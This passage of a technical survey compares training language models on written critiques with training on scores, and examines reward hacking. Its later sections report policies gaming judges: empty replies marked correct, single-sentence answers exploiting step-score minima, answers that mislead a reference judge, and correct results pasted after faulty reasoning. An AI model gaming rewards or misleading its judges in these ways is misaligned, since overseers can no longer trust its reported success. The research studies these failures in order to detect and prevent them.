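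## Whether models learn more from critiques than from scores

Policies trained with critiques usually beat policies trained on scores alone, but in most of the experiments the critic also knew more than the policy, or the policy got extra attempts at hard problems. Training changes a policy's weights to make some tokens more probable and others less, so developers first have to convert a critique into tokens to imitate or into numbers. They have four main ways to do this, and some keep much more of the critique than others.

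### Four routes from text to weights

The simplest route is to imitate revised answers. The policy answers a problem x with y₀, a critic writes a critique c, and the policy reads both and writes a revised answer y₁. Developers keep the revised answers that are right and train the policy to maximise

E[ R(y₁) · log π( y₁ | x ) ]

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability depends only on the problem, so the policy learns to produce the revised answer without seeing the critique. In the alarm-clock example, the revision ends in 4 + 12 + 6 = 22. The corrected numbers survive, but the remark that the first answer misread the problem is lost unless the revision repeats it. SELF took this route, along with direct training on critiques, and finished 2.1 points ahead of RLHF.

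Self-distillation trains the policy to give unaided the answer it gives with feedback in view. It happens inside reinforcement learning, so the policy keeps writing new attempts and revisions as it improves. In the version from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the update follows

E[ A(y₁) · ∇ log π( y₁ | x ) ],  with A(y₁) = R(y₁) − b

where b is the average reward of the policy's first attempts at the problem. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight revisions are. Subtracting the revisions' own average of 1 would leave every advantage at zero, so the policy would learn nothing from a critic that had helped every time. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives each revision an advantage of 0.75.

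An exact version would also weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. On one set of competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, which makes the weights unusable, so the method omits them, which introduces some bias. As with imitation, the critique affects training only through the revised answer.

The same paper tests a variant that uses the full text of the critique. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to predict the critique of its own answer, with the loss −log π( c | x, y₀ ). The policy doesn't practise correcting its answers, so they can improve only indirectly, through the weights it uses both to answer and to predict critiques.

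*Text2Grad* converts comments into rewards on the words they concern, so each token gets its own advantage:

Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π( yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎ )

Converting a critique into rewards on the policy's tokens preserves the location of the error and the judgment that the passage is poor, but loses the correction, because only tokens that the policy wrote can receive a reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* argues that such rewards reduce the text to the same order of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning. This somewhat overstates the loss, since naming the wrong step in a ten-step solution conveys two to three times as much information as a verdict on the whole solution.

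The last route is to reduce the critique to a score, as generative reward models do. The policy maximises the expected value of r(x, y, c), so the error's location, the explanation and the correction are lost before the weights are updated.

### Second attempts at problems the policy had failed

The best-known self-distillation system is Critique-GRPO, first released in 2025. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, motivate it with a test on problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unsolved. They used answer rewards to train three policies on 4,000 mathematics problems, then collected the problems that each policy still failed in all four attempts. These made up 29% of the set for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 17% for Qwen3-8B-Base and under 4% for Qwen3-8B.

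The policies then revised each failed solution after receiving one of three kinds of feedback: only a statement that the solution was incorrect, that statement plus the reference answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, using 500 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times and critiques from a 235B Qwen model. They also tried showing Qwen3-8B its other failed attempts. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one revision was right.

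| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, trained | Qwen3-8B-Base, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, Huang's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 7.1% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect" and the reference answer | 6.9% | 12.2% | 10.7% | – |
| Other failed attempts | – | – | – | 18.8% |
| Critique | 55.4% | 67.0% | 20.0% | 27.6% |
| Critique and other failed attempts | – | – | – | 30.4% |

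In the first test, feedback consisting only of the word "incorrect" led to correct solutions on 7% to 11% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that even minimal feedback in words can help, but another attempt without feedback could produce the same result. A policy that solves a problem one time in fifty has a 92% chance of failing it four times in a row, and an 8% chance of solving it in four more tries. Some of the "persistent" failures are therefore bad luck. The test did not include fresh attempts without feedback, which would show how many.

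Huang's result suggests the opposite. None of the model's 2,000 revisions after a bare "incorrect" was right. Fresh attempts might still have solved a few problems, because a model given its old solution may repeat it.

In both tests critiques did far better than the bare verdict. A retry alone can't explain a rise from 7% to 55%, but the critic's knowledge might. GPT-4o's prompt included the reference answer, and its critiques could end with a section on the correct approach. The answer alone barely helped, so the gain came from something else in the critique, perhaps GPT-4o's diagnosis of the error or its advice on how to solve the problem. In Huang's test, showing the policy its other failed attempts, without a critic, helped it solve about two thirds as many previously failed problems as the critiques did. The critiques were more reliable, though, with 17.0% of all revisions correct,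 compared with 6.7% when the policy saw its other attempts.

A right answer after a critique also doesn't mean that the policy has repaired its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues print one successful revision in full. The problem asks for the cosine of the angle at the apex of a cone, given that the surface area of its inscribed sphere equals the area of its base. The policy's first solution used a wrong equation for the radius and gave the answer as 0. GPT-4o's critique flagged the equation, though for a wrong reason, and gave the correct answer, 7/25. In its revision, the policy again calculated the tangent of half the angle as 1, but in the next line it put 3/4 into the formula instead and obtained 7/25. The true tangent is 3/4, but nothing in the solution leads to it, so this is a miracle step. An answer check would still give the solution full reward.

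### What Critique-GRPO adds in training

GRPO, the baseline, samples eight solutions to each problem and rewards the ones with right answers. Critique-GRPO samples seven. If all seven are wrong, the policy uses critiques to revise them, and the method adds one revision to the group, choosing a correct one if possible. If that revision is correct, it gets an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong solution gets −1/8. Without it, all the advantages would be zero.

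A further change gives more weight to unfamiliar tokens in the revision. If the policy assigns a token probability π, that token's gradient is multiplied by γπ / (π + γ)², with γ set to 0.1. A token with a probability of 10% gets a factor of 0.25, and one with a probability of 90% gets 0.09. Training therefore focuses on where the revision differs from what the policy would normally write.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tests, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits some of its normalising terms.

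| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitating critiques | 34.8% | 54.2% |
| Imitating revised answers | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with the reference answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Models trained to imitate revised answers did four to six points worse than models trained with plain reinforcement learning on scores. Even when critiques produce good training examples, a model that only imitates those examples can learn less than one trained on scores.

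Critique-GRPO beat the best score-only method by 4.4 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger. More than two fifths of that gain appeared even when the critique was only the word "incorrect". The reward contains the same information, so this part of the gain must come from the extra attempts, from selecting a correct revision, or from the weighting of unfamiliar tokens. Step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger.

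In an ablation on the smaller model, most of the improvement also came from parts of the method other than the critiques. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO added 1.5 points. Including a random revision then added 0.6, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and the token weighting added 3.1. The weighting applies only to revisions, so it could not have helped without them, but it doesn't depend on what the critique contained.

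The averages also depend heavily on two competition tests with 70 problems between them. On the smaller model, Critique-GRPO solved 11 more of these problems than Dr. GRPO, which accounts for 83% of its average advantage. Its average gain on the other six tests was 1.0 point. For Qwen3-8B, the same two tests account for about two thirds of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues describe all the differences as significant at the 1% level, but repeating an evaluation on the same 70 problems doesn't make them more representative.

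Training took about as much GPU time with Critique-GRPO as with GRPO, at 245 versus 240 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 315 versus 296 for the larger. These totals presumably exclude GPT-4o's computation, which ran on OpenAI's servers. But Critique-GRPO could make more attempts at some problems. When all seven of its solutions failed, it could also generate seven revisions, for 14 chances at a right answer against GRPO's eight. If each attempt had a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer would be 34% with eight attempts and 51% with 14.

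The strongest evidence that Critique-GRPO doesn't need a stronger model as critic comes from self-critique. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own solutions with access to the reference answers, the average was 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o as critic. Without the reference answers, the model also had to judge whether its solutions were correct, and the average fell to 66.1%. That is still 2.3 points above GRPO with correct answer rewards, but no better than Critique-GRPO with a bare "incorrect" as the critique, where the verdicts came from a reliable check. Knowing the reference answer seems to have mattered more than the critic's size.

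Two smaller tests indicate that a critique's content has some influence. When the researchers reversed the critiques' verdicts, training became unstable and performance fell. Critiques of about 2,000 tokens worked slightly worse than critiques of about 700, perhaps because the policy had more trouble finding the relevant part.

### Learning from a whole group of failures

Huang's method, GOLF, builds on Critique-GRPO. It puts several failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt and asks the policy to combine their sound parts. If few or none of the original attempts succeeded, one good revision replaces a failed attempt. GOLF also rewards the policy for revising well, so the revisions improve during training.

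Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with their own runs of Critique-GRPO and ordinary score-based training. For open-ended chat, a 235B Qwen model compared each answer with one by GPT-4o and returned a verdict and a critique. The score-only baseline used the same judge's verdicts, which avoids the common flaw of giving one condition a better teacher. The table gives the average of six chat and writing scores and the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

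| Training | Chat, Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 39.9 | 67.0 | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.9 | 67.0 | 52.6% | 57.0% |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 | 54.8% | 60.3% |

Critique-GRPO gained at most one point over the score alone. In mathematics, the "critique" in Huang's runs contained only the reference answer and a statement that the model's answer was wrong, so this result is not a failed replication of the full method. In chat, the critic wrote proper critiques, but they added almost nothing to its verdicts when the policy used them one at a time.

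GOLF did better, but its reported average for Llama is probably too high. That average includes a length-adjusted win rate of 69.67 on AlpacaEval, a chat test. The paper's text gives GOLF's improvement on this test as 12.7%, which would make the win rate about 48.7 and the average 46.7. The corrected average would still be almost six points above Critique-GRPO's.

Critiques contributed to GOLF's chat results. Removing them lowered average performance by 18.9%, and removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, performance fell by 4.9% without critiques and 6.6% without the other attempts. The mathematical feedback didn't explain any errors, so GOLF's three-point lead there is evidence for sharing attempts, supplying answers and practising revision, not for critiques in the usual sense.

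The paper also reports 2.2 times the sample efficiency of score-only training, measured in training steps. A GOLF step can include eight revisions per prompt on top of the eight original answers, so most of that advantage could disappear if the comparison counted answers and revisions instead of steps.

Feedback on code doesn't require a strong critic, because running the code produces error messages and lists of failed tests. GOLF used this feedback to reach 47.7% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems, against 44.1% for GRPO. The gain is modest, but GOLF achieved it without critiques from a larger model.

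### The same critiques, used in different ways

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* has the most informative baseline of these studies. Its policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its critic, again a 235B Qwen model, received the problem and the attempted solution but no reference answer.

One baseline, two-turn GRPO, gave the policy the same critiques, let it revise, and rewarded both answers. It lacked only the step that trained the first answer on the revision. The table shows the accuracy of the first answer after training, without a critic. The mathematics results are on MATH-500 after training on each of two problem sets, DAPO and DeepMath.

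| Task | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics, trained on DAPO | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

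Models trained with two-turn GRPO learned to use critiques. On the logic puzzles, their accuracy rose from 35.2% on the first answer to 63.6% after feedback, and on mathematics with DAPO training, it rose from 52.3% to 69.2%. But except on the grid-distance task, little of this gain carried over to answers given without feedback. The critic was the same, so the difference between 35% and 80% on the logic puzzles comes from how training used the critiques.

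The gains over ordinary GRPO are very large on all three puzzles and much smaller in mathematics, at 2 to 8 points. Part of the reason may be that GRPO got stuck on the puzzles. In the shortest-path task, it learned to answer "infeasible" regardless of the grid, so it rarely produced a success to learn from. A critique that named a legal move ended this behavior. Mathematics training started from a policy that already solved 38% of the test problems, so ordinary GRPO had more successes to learn from.

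To separate the effect of the explanation from that of a second attempt, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both the logic puzzles and mathematics. The results on Critique-GRPO need a control like this one, which favours critiques. But the benefit could still come from the critic's superior knowledge, because a model of that size could solve many of the problems itself and put the solution into its comments. The same doubt applies more directly to predicting critiques, the better method on most of these tasks, because the policy is imitating text from a much stronger model.

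Here too the reward depends only on the final answer. In a printed example, five islanders each make a statement, and the policy has to work out who is lying. The critic correctly objected that the first solution assumed one speaker was honest. The revised solution, which has 14 steps, proposes making a truth table and looking for contradictions but does neither, then assigns the roles "based on the logical analysis". Because the assignment is correct, self-distillation would reward all 14 steps.

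Two such examples, one from each paper, are too few to establish how common this is. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 100 answers for logic and factual accuracy, and it rated Critique-GRPO's answers highest. But GPT-4o had also written the critiques used in training, so it may have favoured answers in the style it had encouraged.

### Critiques that improve the score

Critiques can help a policy that never reads them if they improve its reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks without checkable answers, where expert judgment is good but scarce. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans.

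The reward model was a copy of the policy's own base model, so it was much weaker than the expert. Ye and Benton trained the policy on the reward model's numerical scores for a while, collected the expert's written assessments of the policy's latest answers, used them to update the reward model, and then resumed training the policy on its scores.

Each method's success was measured against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. Direct training raised the expert's rating of the stories by 39 points, so a method that raised it by 19.5 would recover 50% of the gain. The table shows the best results for each way of updating the reward model.

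| Reward model | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: expert judgments | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Expert feedback in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer | – | – |

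On the research plans, the reward model did slightly better without the feedback in its prompt. Fine-tuning, in which the reward model learned to reproduce the expert's whole written assessment, including its reasoning and score, worked in both settings.

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model for the stories on the expert's scores alone, and it became unreliable much sooner. Both conditions used the same expert, so its greater knowledge can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a judge learns more from written feedback than from scores, but it doesn't show that critiques lead to better policies in the end, because the 100% mark is the performance of a policy trained only on the expert's scores. The critiques reduced the number of expert judgments needed to reach that mark. The expert was also a language model in both experiments, and human experts may write less consistent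 feedback.

More accurate judging does not always lead to better training. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative reward models rank answers much better than scalar ones but add little when their verdicts serve as rewards. One possible explanation is that a verdict can give answers of different quality the same reward. Suppose a judge compares each of eight answers with a fixed reference answer and gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If all eight win, every advantage is zero, even if the judge could have ranked them perfectly. A less accurate scalar model gives eight different scores, and the policy can learn from the differences. If so, generative judges that return finely graded scores should help more than those that return verdicts. That would fit the result for LatentRM, which reasons in text but returns a finely graded score. The policy trained against it beat the one trained against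 a plain scalar model.

### Separating language from a better teacher

None of these studies varies the language of the feedback while holding the critic's knowledge, the number of attempts and the compute constant. An experiment could do this by giving a policy one of several kinds of help before it retries problems it has just failed.

| Help after a failed attempt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None, and the policy starts afresh | Another attempt |
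| The word "incorrect" | Knowledge that the attempt failed |
| The reference answer | The result to aim for |
| A critique of a different failed attempt at the same problem | The critic's knowledge of the problem |
| A critique of the policy's own attempt | A diagnosis of its error |
| The critic's own full solution | A worked example from the critic |

Each condition would use the same self-distillation method and the same total compute, including the critic's. Another group of policies would train directly on the same critic's scores. The researchers would run the whole experiment once with a copy of the policy as the critic and once with a much stronger model. Neither critic would see the reference answers.

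The differences are small, and the 70 competition problems that account for most of Critique-GRPO's advantage are far too few to detect them. Even with 5,000 test problems and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. Experts would also need to read a sample of the solutions with correct answers, because a policy that has learned to insert the correct result after faulty reasoning would otherwise count as a success.

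The most important comparison is between critiques of the policy's own failed attempt and critiques of someone else's. If both helped the policy equally, it would be learning how the critic would solve the problem, and a worked solution might serve just as well. If critiques of its own attempt helped clearly more, even when a copy of the policy had written them, the advantage would come from the diagnosis of the error.

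## What happens when a model is trained against the score or the critic

A judge that does well on a fixed test can fail once a policy trains against it, because training changes the answers the judge has to assess. This failure is called over-optimisation or reward hacking, and its usual sign is that the judge's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. It affects both scalar reward models and judges that write critiques. It is harder to tell which kind resists this failure longer, because most experiments also differ in how the judges learned, whether anyone updated them, or how hard the policy trained.

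### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge always accepts one type of bad answer and is right about 99% of the time on all others. If that type makes up one in 1,000 of a policy's answers, it lowers the judge's accuracy on a fixed test of those answers by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If training raises that share to 90%, the same judge is right only about 10% of the time.

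The KL penalty slows this down but does not distinguish good answers from overrated ones. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If an overrated answer has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a score 5 points above all the others, its probability rises to about 1.5% with β at 1 and about 69% with β at 0.5.

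A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote. As the policy diverges from those models, more of its answers are unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's errors on them can be large. Training makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors on the answers the policy now produces are mostly overestimates.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

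In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality first rises with the square root of the policy's KL distance from its starting point, then stalls or declines. They found no clear rule for how this depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026).

They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. K is the largest KL distance the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy can raise average true quality by more than

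σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The K is in the formula because a policy close to its starting point can't concentrate on very rare, very good answers. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the data limit is about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 4.7σ, and doubling the limit would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The distance K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. Beyond that distance, the reward model's score can keep rising, but the data can't support any further gain in true quality.

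The proof of the data limit depends on which answers the annotators saw, not on how much they wrote about each one. Replacing every comparison with a pair of detailed critiques would leave the limit unchanged, unless the critiques also revealed something about answers outside the data. The proof excludes that possibility by assuming that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, and critiques might help them, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

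To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the standard of true quality. They used its labels on up to 300,000 pairs to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each of which then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so this model's results are stronger evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger models.

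The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, but a policy in training can learn to write answers that the original would almost never have produced. The labels also came from a reward model instead of people, so the experiments would have missed any fault that it shared with the smaller models.

### Process reward models in training

Scoring every step does not remove the problem. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, set four criteria for a robust process reward model:

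- **Style invariance:** rewording a solution without changing its content leaves the score unchanged.
- **Logic sensitivity:** introducing an error lowers the score substantially.
- **Adversarial resistance:** text optimised to raise the score does not raise it on invalid solutions.
- **Optimisation alignment:** training a policy on the score improves its true accuracy.

On these criteria, process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families both did well on style, and rewording usually changed the score by less than 0.1. Their sensitivity to logic was uneven. According to the paper's text, Skywork was better at detecting a solution paired with the wrong question, but the averages in its appendix are better for Qwen.

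In the adversarial test, optimised text raised the 1.5B Skywork model's average score on flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92, on problems not used to find the text. The 7B Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, and the Qwen model's hardly changed. Each average covers just eight solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy on AIME problems using only the process reward. When the small Skywork model supplied the reward, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while true accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, even though this model had resisted the optimised text.

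The Qwen result comes from how the step scores were combined. A solution's reward was its lowest step score, so the policy learned to write a single sentence with no mathematics. Such an answer contains no wrong step to lower its reward.

The Skywork policy did write solutions. On new problems, they earned an average reward of 0.64, compared with 0.25 before training. Rewording them without changing the mathematics cut the reward to 0.47, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. This is surprising because the model family had seemed insensitive to style in the earlier test. That test used the 7B model and training used the 1.5B one, which may explain part of the difference. But training also reinforces the particular wordings that a scorer overrates, which ordinary rewording would rarely produce.

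The remaining 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero. The policy may have been too weak to learn these problems under any reward, and the paper doesn't report a run with answer checking. The experiment shows that both scorers gave high rewards to bad work, but it doesn't show how much this policy would have improved with a better scorer.

### A frozen scorer and an updated one

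If judges fail because the policy's answers change, new labels on those answers should help. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this outside mathematics in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy proposed changes to the way a language model is built or trained, and the scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, predicted how much each change would help. The scorer's prompt included the results of 100 real experiments. In one version, these results stayed fixed. In the other, the researchers periodically ran some of the policy's highest-rated proposals and added the new results to the prompt.

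At several points in training, they carried out the policy's proposals on a separate set of tasks and counted wrong reinforcements, which are proposals that the scorer rated above their group's average but that turned out to be below it.

| Training step | Frozen scorer | Updated scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18% | 30–36% |
| 64 | 46% | 30–36% |
| 128 | 55% | 30–36% |

Both versions of the scorer had the same records at step 16, because the first update came later. The frozen scorer's better result at that step must therefore come from variation between the runs or their samples, which suggests that the other figures are imprecise too. A second comparison avoids this problem by giving both versions identical proposals. At step 128, the scorer with the original records ordered 44% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, and the scorer with the updated records ordered 61% correctly.

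In one example of this failure, the frozen scorer predicted a clear benefit from changing how much text one model processed per update, but the change was harmful. By step 64, the policy included it in 79% of its proposals for that model, up from about 30%. In the version with an updated scorer, the researchers tried seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The scorer then began to penalise the change, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

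The final policy's average gain on its main group of tasks was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text when Lin and colleagues ran these checks on the highest-rated proposals, but 10.8 when they checked the same number at random. Overrated proposals are likely to be near the top of the ranking, where random checks often miss them.

Starting with a better scorer does not remove the need to update it during training. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that, on an arithmetic puzzle, the policy exploited a frozen learned scorer within a few hundred updates, however good the scorer was at the start. Refitting the scorer after every update kept its predictions in a sensible range. Wang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that MetaRM lost accuracy when they froze it.

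### Judges that accept empty answers

The frozen scorer, GPT-6-sol, reasons in text before it predicts, but that did not keep it reliable. Some generative judges fail in a much simpler way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* how they noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to write replies of under 30 tokens with no reasoning or answer, and the judge, a 72B Qwen model, was marking them correct even though it had the reference answer.

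They then tested many judges on ten such replies across five sets of questions. For each judge, the table shows the share it accepted and how well it agreed with people on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
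| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 0.8% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-32B match human judgments about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the empty replies and Master-RM-32B accepts almost none. Agreement with humans was measured on ordinary answers, too few of which are empty to show the difference.

The judges in this table gave their verdicts directly. Zhao and colleagues also had two of them reason first and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered the 72B model's acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school mathematics alone, the 7B model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Written reasoning is therefore not a reliable defence, at least in models that aren't trained for it.

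Training on examples worked much better. The two Master-RM models learned from 160,000 ordinary judgments, plus 20,000 opening sentences that were cut from solutions and labelled as wrong. They rejected nearly all the empty replies in the test, none of which had appeared in training. This training repairs a known fault, but a policy trained against the models could still find a different one.

### Which faults a policy finds

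A judge's fault affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the starting policy produces a type of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a type that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. They call this number the type's exposure.

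The model learned to exploit at least one type in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first type it exploited had the highest exposure, but that type had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge scored 93.3%, and a second, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the first specifically to check answers, scored 97.9%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted one type of empty answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other.

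Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An empty answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts in its group of eight, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. Flawed judges are thus most dangerous on problems the policy can't yet solve, which are also where advocates of critiques expect the most benefit from them.

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to produce the empty answers. Without this fine-tuning, only 19 of about 175,000 answers were of these types, and the policy did not learn to exploit any of them within 300 training steps. The experiment predicts which fault a policy will find first, but not how soon an ordinary policy would find one.

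### Written reasoning against direct scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of the two formats under training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference for quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave the score directly and others reasoned first. They then trained policies on general requests, such as essays and advice, using each judge's scores as the reward.

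In the table, agreement with the reference judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 14B | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| Direct score, 14B, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| Reasoning first, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning first, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
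| Reasoning first, 8B, no examples of the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell late in training |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference less often than either 14B judge, but the policies trained on it scored far higher. A larger direct judge only delayed the failure, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The answers themselves cast doubt on this apparent win for written reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from one of the high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to mislead the reference judge systematically without doing what the user asked. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate public test, where this 8B policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the method didn't stop it.

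The last row of the table suggests why the other reasoning judges did so well by this measure. They had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to mislead one could mislead both. The experiment shows that direct scores and written reasoning fail differently when a policy is trained against them, but it can't establish that training against reasoning judges produces better answers, because the measure of quality also failed.

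### A critic that trains alongside the policy

Another approach is to keep the judge fixed and train a critic to point out faults to it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with competition-style mathematics. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether each final answer was right. If the judge gave the solver 0.75, the critic got 0.25.

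| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checking | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer can't tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

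In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made the critiques somewhat less detailed.

Kenton and colleagues put less pressure on the judge when they added the critic, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training would delay exploitation of the judge even if the critiques were useless. The higher peak is harder to explain by slower training, so the critic probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the stability came from the critic.

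### People as judges

People can also fail as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested models on programming problems and questions about long stories. After ordinary RLHF, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers, and the paper presents this increase as an unintended result of the training.

Other researchers later examined the code and disputed that description. For the story questions, the software had cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so the policy usually lacked the passage it needed. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When these researchers repeated the training, their policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

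The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and had it reason before answering. The reward and true accuracy now rose together. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the earlier fall in accuracy, and the older policy or its way of answering must have contributed.

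Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's input, because people with little time can't check a long source either, and that shortening inputs is common practice. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these choices. The critics reran only one version of the question-answering experiment, without human evaluators. They did not retrain the programming policies, for which about 30% of the problem descriptions had been too long to fit.

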